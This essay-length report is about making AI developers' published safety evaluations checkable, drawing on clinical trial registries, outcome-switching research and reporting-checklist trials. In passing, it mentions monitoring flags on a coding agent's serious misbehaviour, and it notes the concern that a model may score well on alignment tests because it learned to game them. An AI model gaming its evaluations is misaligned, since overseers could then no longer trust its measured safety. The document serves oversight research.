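# Making AI developers' yearly safety reports checkable

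## What AI developers report about their safety tests

Companies that build advanced AI models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, test those models for danger and publish what they find. These tests, called evaluations, examine what a model can do or how it behaves under stated conditions. In a simple evaluation, testers send the model a fixed list of harmful requests and count how often it complies. In a more complex one, they give the model a computer and see whether it can break into a target system. The published accounts are self-reports, because the company that built the model also chose the tests, ran most of them and wrote up the results.

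Outsiders depend on these self-reports because few have the access needed to repeat the tests. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade nine AI companies, is based largely on what the companies choose to publish. The institute says it cannot independently verify their claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Drug companies, factories and listed firms also report on themselves, and over several decades other people have developed ways to check what they report.

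### The documents and their readers

The most detailed document is the system card (some developers say "model card"), which a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and covers seven areas, from skill at cyberattacks to the model's apparent welfare. Anthropic's staff ran most of the evaluations, and outside groups ran some. One of these groups was METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and its findings on automated AI research agreed with Anthropic's. Developers can also revise a card after publishing it. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, and the card's change log had six entries by the end of the month. One corrected scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, which OpenAI had first run with the wrong configuration.

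A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic's framework has a threshold, CB-1, for a model that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon, and a higher one, CB-2, for a model that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Applying this policy in the September card, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve policies provide for their own later revision, and nine set out when or how often the company will test.

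Developers do some of their reporting in answer to questions from outside organizations. The Future of Life Institute sends companies a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered in 2026. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index and the G7's Hiroshima process also run yearly reporting exercises. Legislators have begun to require reports too. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the European Union, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws.

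*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes how researchers at AI companies read rivals' system cards and risk reports to learn how others handle practical problems, but generally find too little detail to be much use. Governments and academics want other information. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed sharing different material with different readers. Governments would see all of it, including details of future training runs, while other developers and independent experts would see test results, incidents and safeguards. Anyone can read a public system card, including would-be attackers, so developers can have good reasons for leaving things out, which makes it harder to spot omissions made for worse reasons.

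### Three faults

A developer's report on its own safety tests can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. For example, the developer may change a method, a category or a commitment between years without giving readers of the new report any way to know. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to safety frameworks, describes a developer that used to promise a full risk assessment after a fourfold growth in "effective compute", a measure of the computing effort behind a model. The developer replaced this promise with a risk report every three to six months. It announced the new timetable but did not mention that it had removed the old trigger.

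An omission is a test, result or commitment that belongs in the report but is missing. Developers use their own models in-house for research and for evaluating other models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that a company that reports only when it releases a model may never report those uses. It suggests a separate document every few months instead.

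An inflated claim goes further than the tests behind it. In its September card, Anthropic reported testing whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an online influence campaign. The score fell inside the range that the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared to have hit its ceiling and the people being influenced were simulated. Claiming that the model was below the threshold would have been inflated, and arguably so would claiming that it was above.

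### A category that disappears

This invented example has all three faults. In year one, a developer sends its model 400 harmful requests, 80 in each of five categories. The model complies with 12, including 8 in one category. In year two, the developer drops that category and sends 320 requests in the other four categories. The model complies with 4 of those requests.

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
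| Category later dropped | 8 of 80 (10%) | no figure |
| Four categories kept | 4 of 320 (1.25%) | 4 of 320 (1.25%) |
| Headline figure | 12 of 400 (3.0%) | 4 of 320 (1.25%) |

The headline rate falls by more than half, and the developer can truthfully publish both percentages. But the model complied exactly as often as before on the four categories that appear in both years. The entire drop comes from no longer counting the category where the model did worst.

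How much of this a reader can see depends on how finely the developer reports. With the two percentages alone, it looks like progress. With the totals, 12 of 400 and then 4 of 320, a careful reader notices that 80 requests have gone but cannot tell how many failures went with them. The missing category might have held none of the twelve or all of them. The year-one rate on the other four could therefore have been anything from 0% to 3.75%, and the model might have become better or worse. Counts by category settle it with one subtraction. (Percentages by category would do as well, but only for a reader who knew that the five sets were the same size.)

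OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has a table of safety scores for seven models in eight categories of forbidden content, but it doesn't give the number of prompts behind each score. OpenAI explained under the table that it had changed the categories since its previous card, merging "harassment" into "hate" and renaming "violence" as "gore", so readers can at least allow for those changes. Without the number of prompts, it is harder to judge the differences between models. The share of acceptable answers on gore fell from 0.800 for GPT-5.5 to 0.708 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship, and to 0.585 for the small model Luna. OpenAI acknowledged that gore was an exception to otherwise steady results. The smallest set of prompts that could produce all seven gore scores has 65 prompts. If that is the true size, Sol gave six fewer acceptable answers than GPT-5.5, which could easily be luck, and Luna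 gave fourteen fewer, which is less likely to be. Readers should not have to work out the number of prompts themselves to judge this.

### What to hold a report against

Someone who suspects the invented developer has four places to look.

The easiest way to check a developer's yearly safety report is to compare it with an earlier one. If both give counts by category, anyone can spot a misleading change within minutes. However, a mistake made the same way every year will look like consistency.

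Readers could also spot the gap if the developer had published a dated plan listing its five categories before testing began. They would see that the year-two report covered only four, even if they had never seen the year-one report. Safety frameworks that commit a company to testing at set times already help in this way to a small extent. But a plan wouldn't show that tests were missing for a danger nobody had thought to include.

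Without relying on the developer's paperwork, a university group could send the model 80 requests of its own in the missing category and find that the model still complies with about one in ten. But the group would have trouble knowing which model it had tested. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that seven of nine providers publish safety figures and six compare one version with the next, though none gives the public a way to link those figures to the model customers are using. If the group's figure differs from the developer's, the developer may have inflated its claim, or the model may have changed in the meantime.

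The remaining comparison is with the developer's own stored records: the requests, the model's answers, the grading rules and the settings of each run. An outsider could use them to check whether the developer stopped testing the fifth category or tested it and withheld the result, which the other comparisons mostly cannot show. The records would also show whether the count of 4 in "4 of 320" is correct. But the company holds them, so an outsider can see them only if somebody kept them, and only with the company's consent or under some legal power.

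A claim is checkable when an outsider can make at least one of these comparisons.

### Claims that could turn out wrong

A comparison is of little use if no result could refute it. In the summary of its September card, OpenAI writes that "GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol", where "aligned" means, roughly, inclined to do what people intend and stay within its authority. This claim is hard to refute, because if Astra did worse than Sol on some new test, OpenAI could reply that it did better overall.

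The company also reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as Sol did. Slightly tighter wording would make this claim falsifiable, meaning that the wording fixes in advance a finding that would count against it: *on this list of 54,000 tasks, this version of our monitoring system raised at most half as many serious flags against this version of Astra as against this version of Sol*. If a recount found 60% as many serious flags for Astra as for Sol, the claim would be wrong.

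It is still not checkable, because the tasks are internal and outsiders have neither the list nor the flags. In practice, a report can have one of the two properties without the other, and it needs both.

Cotra thinks much of the current discussion of auditing and verification is premature. She argues that companies' claims about the risk of humans losing control of AI systems are too general to prove or disprove, and that nobody has settled how to measure that risk. A model may score well on an alignment test because its training taught it to game tests of that kind. She would rather see outside investigators and the companies themselves produce and publish far more evidence than see auditors check existing claims. Counts by category and precise wording partly meet this objection, because they are additional evidence that scientists as well as auditors can use. The rest of the objection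 stands, because a developer could report a poor test precisely and still pass every check.

### Why this is harder than accounting

AI developers' safety test results are harder to compare from year to year than a company's revenue. Revenue is counted in the same currency under rules that change slowly, while the test, the model and the danger can all change within a year, and sometimes within a few months.

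OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card on 9 July 2026 and the GPT-6 Astra card eight weeks later. Between the two, it changed the main measure in its table of forbidden content from the share of answers that are not unsafe to a "safe completion rate" that also covers the model's actions. It also retired two tests of prompt injection (attacks that insert malicious instructions into the material a model works with) because recent models pass them almost every time. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the top level of its scale for cyberattack capability, which GPT-5.6 had not. Anthropic's estimate of the risk that misaligned models will cause a catastrophe rose from "very low" to "low" in its September card, which cited incidents during cybersecurity tests.

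OpenAI warns readers that scores from its earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones. It instead provides a table that shows older models' scores on the current tests beside the new model's. This is a sound fix, but the older model in the table may be a later version than the one the earlier card described. There is no such fix for comparisons between companies. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) point out in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* that developers often test different things. When they do use the same test, they may use different versions of it or give the model different tools.

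Even a developer that wants to check its own predictions may be unable to. In the card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated how often the model would produce forbidden content in public use, the kind of dated prediction that an outsider would hope to hold a company to. By July OpenAI had the real figures, but it had changed its estimation method so much that it could not fairly compare them with the estimates. It told readers this and said it would make such comparisons a priority for future cards.

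## Clinical trial registries: the plan on record before the result

A dated plan would have exposed the invented developer's missing category. Medical researchers have published such plans since 2000, when two public registries of clinical trials opened, ClinicalTrials.gov and the ISRCTN Registry. One aim was to curb selective reporting. A trial usually measures many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure, and its researchers are supposed to judge the treatment by one or two primary outcomes. If they choose these after seeing the data, they can pick whichever came out well. Pre-registration makes this harder because researchers publish a dated record of what they will measure, and how, before anyone knows the results.

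When a trial measures many outcomes, chance alone can produce significant results for researchers to pick from. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) examined 67 trials from leading medical journals, for which researchers had planned an average of nearly 14 outcomes each. Suppose a treatment does nothing and its trial measures 14 unrelated outcomes. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the chance that at least one outcome shows a significant difference is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. Real outcomes tend to move together, which lowers that chance, but it stays well above 5%.

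### From first entry to posted results

A trial's sponsor, the organisation responsible for it, first fills in a registry entry. The World Health Organization's minimum list for an entry includes the condition, the treatment, who can take part, the number of patients, the primary outcomes and the main secondary ones. In 2005 an international committee of medical journal editors began requiring trials to be registered before the first patient joins, as a condition of publication, and thousands of journals now claim to follow that rule. US law gives sponsors until 21 days after the first patient enrols, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*.

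Sponsors can edit an entry later, since plans often change for good reasons. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps each earlier version with its date, so a reader can see which outcomes the sponsor planned to measure when the trial began.

Finally, the sponsor posts the results. For trials that US law covers, the deadline is generally one year after the primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data on the primary outcome. Sponsors can apply for more time, for example if they are still seeking approval for a new drug, as Califf, Cutler and colleagues (2025) explain in *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*.

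Before registries, outsiders could not see a trial that nobody published, but now it leaves an entry with a completion date and no results. Registries also let outsiders detect outcome switching, in which researchers report different outcomes from those they registered without saying so. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (TARG Meta-Research Group, 2023) gives the example of a brain treatment for tremor. The registered primary outcome was the severity of complications, and a tremor score was secondary. In the published paper, the primary outcome was the change in hand tremor after three months. Someone who read only the paper would have had no reason to suspect that the primary outcome was originally a measure of safety.

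The group pooled earlier surveys of more than 6,000 studies, almost all of them medical, and estimated that 29% to 37% had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. Many of the surveys did not record whether the researchers had disclosed the change, so some of these discrepancies will be harmless.

### Heart trials before and after 2000

If researchers used to pick their best outcomes to report, registering trials in advance should have made successes rarer. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, checked this in 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none of which had been registered in advance, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, all of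 which had been registered in advance, only 2 (8%) did.

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. If their researchers had been free to choose a primary outcome afterwards, between 12 and 14 of the trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, which is close to the old rate.

But other things besides registration also changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some rival explanations fairly well. The later trials were no less likely to compare the treatment with a placebo, and most of the treatments had already passed earlier tests. Industry support was very common after 2000, and it would be expected to push results towards success. Other explanations remain possible, because ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more involved in running its trials. Very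 large trials also often find no benefit. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 of 120 (28%) found a benefit on the primary outcome, though the later trials' 8% is low even by that standard.

The early heart trials may also have succeeded more often because of what they measured, but this seems to explain little of the gap. Ten of the 17 early successes were on bodily measurements such as weight, blood pressure or the state of an artery, which are easier to change than the number of deaths. Most of the later trials counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events. Among trials that counted such events, 7 of the 14 early ones showed a benefit, compared with 1 of the 21 later ones.

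Kaplan and Irvin correctly say that their design does not allow causal conclusions. Every trial in the later group was registered, so the data cannot separate the effect of registration from that of other changes at the same time. The best reason to think registration explains part of the difference between the groups is that 12 trials found a benefit on an outcome other than their primary one.

### Fifty-eight letters to the editor

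Registered plans only help if someone compares them with the published papers. In the COMPare project, Goldacre and colleagues did this for every trial that five leading journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They took the outcomes that the researchers had specified before the trial began from the full protocol if it was public, and from the registry entry if not, then searched the paper for each one. If the researchers had declared a change to an outcome in the paper, the team counted it as correctly reported.

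Even under this generous rule, 58 of the 67 trials had discrepancies. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and only 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes without declaring them as new. The team wrote to the journal about each of the 58 trials.

| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 (some online only) |
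| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2 (online only) |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |

*The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish the letters it accepted. Only one of the 58 trials, in the *BMJ*, received a formal correction to its outcomes.

All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting checklist that requires authors to report every planned outcome and explain any change. The *New England Journal*'s editors replied that they had never required authors to comply. They added that any interested reader could compare the paper with the plan, which took Goldacre's team one to seven hours per trial. They and *JAMA*'s editors also cited a lack of space, although the papers in the sample included an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes each.

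Editors at *Annals* made a better argument, that planned outcomes can turn out to be badly chosen and pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". They had also reviewed the documents for one of the disputed trials and found nothing that would change its interpretation. Goldacre's team had not tried to show that the switches misled doctors or harmed patients, so the 87% figure measures broken reporting rules rather than wrong conclusions. But CONSORT already allows researchers to replace a bad outcome if they disclose the change, and Goldacre's team was objecting to undisclosed changes.

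Giving the information to someone whose job is to check it may not be enough either. The TARG group describes a later experiment in which researchers sent peer reviewers details of each study's registration to try to reduce discrepancies, but this made no detectable difference.

### What the latest entry can hide

Goldacre's team went back to the version of each registry entry that was in force before the trial started. A reader who opens only the current version can miss a change of outcome. If a sponsor registers deaths as the primary outcome, changes the entry to hospital visits once the data are in, and then publishes a paper about hospital visits, the paper will match the current entry.

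Researchers downloaded the stored versions of the registry entries for 1,746 randomised trials that German university medical centres completed between 2009 and 2017. In 23% of the trials, the primary outcome changed after the trial had started. In 8%, the change was major, meaning someone had added or dropped a primary outcome, or swapped it with a secondary one. Some major changes came suspiciously late. In 49 trials, one came between completion and publication, and in 36, one came after publication.

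The researchers also read the papers from a random sample of 292 of these trials. In 41% of them, the paper's primary outcome differed from the latest registry entry. In another 14%, the two matched, but the registry history showed that the outcome had changed earlier. Altogether, 161 of the 292 trials had a change at some stage, and only two papers (1%) mentioned it.

Only 13 of the 41 hidden cases involved a major change, and the researchers counted added or missing detail as minor. They also agreed only moderately with one another when comparing papers with registry entries. Still, about one trial in 23 had a hidden major change, which is a strong reason to keep old versions and read them. The same applies to AI developers' safety frameworks, which companies sometimes edit without announcing every change.

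### Entries too vague to check

The *Annals* editors also objected that registry entries are often vague, outdated or wrong. This objection has some merit, since Goldacre's team found three different sets of planned outcomes for one trial, all from the same period, in two registries and a protocol.

*Outcome switching in cohort studies of interventions* measured how vague the registry entries were for 124 studies in which researchers compared groups of patients receiving different care. By its definition, a complete primary outcome has four parts: what the researchers will measure, how they will express it for each patient, how they will summarise it for the group, and when they will measure it. Only 30 of the 124 entries (24%) had all four. "Visual acuity at six months", for instance, has only the first and last, so the researchers could report either the final score or the improvement,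 and either the average or the share of patients who passed some cut-off.

A vague entry can therefore hide a switch, and surveys of switching probably miss many. Even so, checking found switched outcomes in 60 of the 124 studies (48%), and the authors explained the switch in only two. Of the 57 studies with a switch whose results could be assessed, 44 (77%) had switched in favour of statistically significant findings, more than would be expected from honest tidying-up.

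Goldacre and colleagues suggest that when an entry is too vague to check, the paper should say that the researchers had not properly specified their outcomes. This makes whoever wrote the entry responsible for its vagueness. A registry could go further and refuse an entry until all four parts are filled in, which would be much easier than arguing about a vague entry years later.

### Results that never arrive

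An overdue result is the easiest failure to spot, because a computer can compare a trial's completion date with today's date. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces the reporting law but does not publicly track compliance. The University of Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science tracks it in *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, which names the sponsors of overdue trials and estimates the fines the government could have imposed.

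The FDA sends a preliminary notice and, if the sponsor does nothing, a formal notice of noncompliance. Califf and colleagues at the FDA say this works very well for the trials that receive notices. The agency sent its latest formal letters to two drug companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October 2026, as Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*.

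The law's narrow reach is a bigger limit. By the FDA's preliminary count, fewer than 15% of the registered studies that began between January 2017 and January 2023 were legally required to register and post results. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* shows that in October 2020, 1,468 of the universities' trials, about nine in ten of those due to report, were past the one-year mark with no results on the US registry. Only four were then counted as breaking US law, although a court ruling that February had extended the duty to older trials, so the true number was probably higher. Some of the missing results may have appeared in journals, but people relying on the registry would not have found them there, and regulators had little reason to demand them.

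### Pre-registration in AI safety testing

AI safety testing has no equivalent of these registries, and few testers register plans voluntarily. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) calls pre-registration "virtually non-existent" in the field. That is a researcher's judgement rather than a count, but other checks are scarce too. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published AI test results and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-test pairs. Its reporting framework includes pre-registration, but its database leaves plans made before a test to separate registration systems, because developers' publications rarely contain evidence of such plans.

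Gringras's own study is one of the exceptions. It tests whether a model's safety scores stay the same inside a scaffold, the software that turns a model into a working product, for instance by dividing a task among several copies of it. Gringras gave six models questions on bias, truthfulness, flattery and needless refusal, both directly and through three kinds of scaffold, and analysed 60,112 answers. Before collecting the data, Gringras registered the hypotheses, statistical methods, scoring rules and a margin of two percentage points within which a scaffold would count as making no practical difference. Two scaffolds fell within the margin. The third, which splits each question among separate copies of the model, cut the share of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points.

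The published paper lists nine departures from the plan, four of which Gringras later corrected. Those that remain include a sixth model, a different statistical method and a mistaken limit on the length of answers. A more basic problem was that the questions originally registered as a test of flattery turned out to test knowledge of AI. Gringras registered a replacement set in an addendum and kept the originals as a comparison. A history this messy is probably normal, but readers usually can't see it.

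Scoring caused the most trouble. The registered plan called for a second AI model to judge whether a model had refused a request. An earlier version of the paper instead used a program that looked for typical refusal phrases. The two methods agreed poorly, scoring 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Gringras has since returned to the registered judge and compared the methods on five exploratory findings. The phrase-matching program would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. In one, a fall of 14.2 points for a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek became a rise of 3.6 points. In another, the rate at which information leaked between parts of a scaffold dropped from 39.3% to 4.4%.

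Researchers in a heart trial can usually agree on whether a patient has died, but in an AI evaluation the scoring rule and the form of the question are part of the outcome. In one experiment, Gringras found that models resisted flattering the user 33.7% of the time when choosing from a list of answers, and 53.3% of the time when answering the same questions in their own words. The two forms also needed different scoring methods, which may explain some of the gap. A developer that tried both forms and published the better figure would be switching outcomes, even though the name of the test stayed the same.

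Gringras departed from the plan despite its registration, but the record showed the departure, and in this case the author acted on it.

### What a developer would have to register

An AI evaluation needs more than the four parts of a complete medical outcome, because more of the set-up can change. A usable entry for the invented developer with its 400 harmful requests might look like this.

| What the entry fixes | Too vague | Checkable |
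|---|---|---|
| Model | "our next flagship" | the snapshot (one fixed version with a permanent identifier) that customers will use |
| Requests | "a range of harmful requests" | 400 requests, 80 in each of five named categories |
| Conditions | "standard settings" | one attempt per request, no tools, stated safeguards switched on |
| Scoring | "automated grading" | a named version of the judge model, with its full instructions |
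| Result | "compliance rate" | number of requests complied with, by category, with unreadable answers listed separately |
| Conclusion | "acceptable risk" | more than 4 of 80 in any category counts as a failure |
| Deadline | "in due course" | the day of release, or 90 days after testing if there is no release |

With an entry like this for year two, the registry would have shown the missing fifth result as overdue. The deadline also covers models that a company uses only in-house. Medicine's one-year deadline would be far too long for an industry in which one developer published two major system cards eight weeks apart.

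Some of the tools for putting a plan on record already exist. For *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the researchers put their predictions, questions, pass marks and scoring programs into a single file before producing any data. They computed a hash of the file, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the contents. Their software checked the model's identifier after every call and stopped if it was wrong. If they found a flaw in the plan, they had to create a new version, keep the old one and flag the difference in the results.

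Hashes would also let a developer commit to test questions without making them public. A developer cannot safely publish a list of requests about weapons, and even harmless questions lose their value if later models train on them. The developer could publish the list's hash and give the list to an auditor, who could later confirm that nobody had changed it. The public would still have to trust the auditor's judgment that the questions were good.

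A harder problem is that a developer can test first and register later. A clinical trial takes months or years to produce results, but a model can answer 400 requests in minutes. A developer could run ten versions of a test in private, then register the one its model passes. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), a study by outside researchers, avoided this by registering its plan on 25 March 2026 and then testing only models released after that date. Developers have their own models long before release, so a registration date is weaker evidence that they hadn't already run the test. They would need to register before the final version of the model existed, and an outsider would need to see the logs of earlier test runs.

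### Tests nobody planned

Much valuable safety testing cannot be planned this way. Testers looking for unknown failures follow up whatever seems strange and change their methods as they go. If a registry treated every unplanned finding as a switched outcome, it would penalise developers for reporting surprises, and the easiest way for them to avoid the penalty would be to stop looking for unknown failures.

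Exploratory results therefore need their own part of the report, with different rules. They can show that a model is capable of something, since one confirmed example is enough, but not how often it happens, because the testers looked where they expected to find failures. A developer could still register in advance how many people will search, for how long and with what access, and promise to publish every serious failure they find. Without that record, readers of a report that lists no serious failures cannot tell whether the testers searched thoroughly or only briefly.

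In the study of future models, the researchers separated confirmatory from exploratory results even though their plan was already fixed. They counted only the first eligible model as a confirmatory test and labelled their results on the next five as exploratory follow-up. Gringras labelled the experiment on question formats exploratory because the main results had prompted it, even though its design was fixed before the data came in.

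An exploratory finding can also become a planned test. Suppose the invented developer's testers discover that its model complies with harmful requests written as poems. The developer can describe the examples in this year's report, then register 80 new requests of that kind as a sixth category for next year.

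## Reporting checklists and templates: fuller reports or truer ones?

A registry entry sets what a report should contain before anyone has results. Checklists and templates serve a similar purpose later, when the author is writing the report. Medical researchers have had them since the 1990s, and several groups have recently proposed templates for AI evaluations.

A report is complete if every field is filled in, and accurate if its entries are true. Suppose a template asks the invented developer how many of the 80 requests in the fifth category its model complied with, and the true answer is 8. The developer could leave the field blank, write 8 or write 2. Anyone can see that the blank report is incomplete, but only someone with the test logs can tell whether 8 or 2 is accurate. Nearly all the research on checklists has measured completeness.

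### Asking authors for a checklist

The ARRIVE guidelines, published in 2010, list what a paper about an animal experiment should report. Many journals endorsed them, but papers hardly improved. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested a firmer policy at the journal *PLOS ONE*. The researchers randomly divided 1,689 papers submitted in 2015 into two groups. Authors in one group received an email saying their paper could not go forward until they completed an ARRIVE checklist, with a page number for each item. The journal handled the other group as usual. Authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know about the trial, and the assessors who scored the 672 accepted papers did not know which group each came from.

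No paper in either group met all 38 parts of the guidelines. The median paper met 39.5% of the relevant parts in the checklist group and 36.8% in the other. The checklist clearly improved only the reporting of the animals' living conditions, such as food and lighting, which 74% of papers in the checklist group described, against 52% in the other. Only 19% of papers in each group covered whether the person measuring the results knew which animals had received the treatment, a detail that matters much more for bias. Reporting of random assignment may also have improved (42% against 29%), but that analysis was unplanned.

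The request was weaker than it sounded, because the journal still processed a paper if its authors ignored the request twice, and nobody compared the completed checklists with the papers. Still, 301 of the 332 authors in the checklist group returned one. The checklist listed what to report, with a space for the page number, but most of the items were still missing from their papers. Either they left much of the form blank or they claimed to have reported things they had not. The trial cannot show which, because Hair and colleagues scored the papers and not the forms.

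Other researchers have tried to make checklists easier to use. Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*, worked with 46 medical journals that endorsed the CONSORT checklist without requiring authors to submit it. Authors revising their papers used a website, which gave half of them a checklist tailored to their type of trial. Many of the people involved seem to have paid little attention. The researchers had to drop 127 of 324 papers, mostly because these did not report randomised trials, and authors gave the website a wrong description of their trial for almost a quarter of the rest.

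Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, tested reminders to reviewers instead. They ran two trials, one with papers reporting clinical trial results and one with papers describing plans for clinical trials. In each, the reviewers of half the papers received an email asking them to check for ten important, often neglected items.

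A checklist may come too late if the paper is already written. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, gave authors a Word document that listed the required items under each heading and linked to examples. The comparison group received only general advice and the name of the right guideline.

| Trial | What one group received | Papers scored | Items reported, that group | Items reported, comparison group |
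|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair and colleagues | Request for a checklist | 672 | 39.5% (median) | 36.8% (median) |
| Hopewell and colleagues | Tailored checklist | 197 | 51% | 47% |
| Speich and colleagues, results | Reminder to reviewers | 243 | 69.3% | 66.6% |
| Speich and colleagues, plans | Reminder to reviewers | 178 | 46.1% | 45.6% |
| Struthers and colleagues | Writing template | 37 | 57% | 50% |

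Each trial scored different items, so the percentages are comparable only within a row. The differences all point the same way, but each is small and could be due to chance. The trials do not rule out a modest benefit, since the 95% confidence interval for the tailored checklist runs from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 10. The result for the writing template is the most uncertain, because only 37 of the 130 authors sent back a finished paper. Struthers and colleagues point to an earlier trial, COBWEB, in which a similar writing aid helped, but its participants were students writing parts of a paper in an organised session. A template may work well for people who use it.

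### Forms that did not match the paper

Checklists can be inaccurate. Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018), in *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported*, picked 12 clinical trials at random from three journals that publish authors' checklists. Six of the trials needed a special version of the checklist, which none of their authors had used. Of the other six checklists, only one matched its paper on all six core items the researchers compared.

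In one paper, for instance, the authors ticked the item on how they hid the random order of treatments until each participant had been assigned one. The paper said only that someone had picked a card blindly, which doesn't explain how they hid the order. The authors may well have believed they had answered the question. Blanco and colleagues think misunderstanding is one likely cause of the mismatches, and that a completed form alone may falsely reassure editors and reviewers.

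Twelve trials are too few to estimate how common this is, but a survey of animal research found the same problem. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* examined 250 studies from 2018. Eighteen claimed to comply with ARRIVE, but none came close to complying. Only three included a checklist, and the checklists also didn't match the papers. Information on the animals' health and welfare was sometimes missing or marked "not relevant".

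### When somebody checks

Reporting improved in a small trial where an expert used the checklist to examine the paper. Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, randomly divided 24 papers submitted to *BMJ Open* into two groups. For half of the papers, Blanco used the authors' own checklists to look up eight core items and wrote a request about each fault, which the editor sent to the authors with the reviewers' comments. A typical request was to state exactly who did not know which treatment patients had received, instead of just calling the trial "double-blind".

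After revision, papers in this group adequately reported an average of 7.0 of the eight items, compared with 5.7 in the other group. After adjustment for the papers' initial quality, the gain was 1.4 items (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.6). This evidence comes from only one checker at one journal, and the researchers had to estimate final scores for six papers that the journal rejected before revision. But the effect is plausible, because a specific request from the editor who will decide whether to publish is harder to ignore than a general list.

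The checking took an average of 87 minutes per paper. If each evaluation took as long to check as a paper, a system card with 40 evaluations would take about 58 hours, which a large AI company could easily staff.

Checkers may not need to be experts. Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, recruited 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a clinical trial. After some online training, each checked one paper using COBPeer, a form that breaks eight CONSORT topics into yes-or-no questions and includes a check of whether the primary outcome matches the registry. The study team compared the junior researchers' answers with comments the journals' reviewers had made on the same papers. Pairs of experienced reviewers decided which items were actually faulty.

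| | Junior researchers with the form | Journals' usual reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty items caught | 352 of 421 (84%) | 80 of 421 (19%) |
| Sound items wrongly criticised | 241 of 650 (37%) | 131 of 650 (20%) |

The usual reviewers were about as likely to criticise a sound item as a faulty one, but nobody had specifically asked them to check these items, and they had the rest of the paper to consider. The junior researchers caught far more faults, but about four in ten of their criticisms were unfounded. Some of these probably arose because their form set a stricter standard than the experts did, who counted an omission only if it would seriously hinder someone reviewing the evidence. An editor would need to filter the criticisms before sending them to authors.

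Of the nine questions, only the registry question requires checking a paper against an outside record. The experts found a switched primary outcome in 36 papers. The junior researchers spotted 22 of these, and the usual reviewers spotted 4. Chauvin and colleagues did not test whether authors would then have corrected their papers.

### The *Nature* checklist and honest noes

The largest improvement came at *Nature* and its sister journals, which from May 2013 required life science authors to complete a checklist while revising their papers. *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compared papers submitted before and after the change, and matched them with papers on similar topics in other journals. It focused on four items: random assignment, blinding (keeping researchers unaware of which animals had which treatment), how researchers chose the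 sample size, and whether they left any animals out of the analysis.

The number of animal studies that covered every item that applied to them rose from 0 of 203 to 31 of 189 (16%). In the other journals, it went from 1 of 164 to 1 of 189. Reporting of single items improved much more. For example, the share of *Nature* papers that addressed blinding rose from about 6% to 63%.

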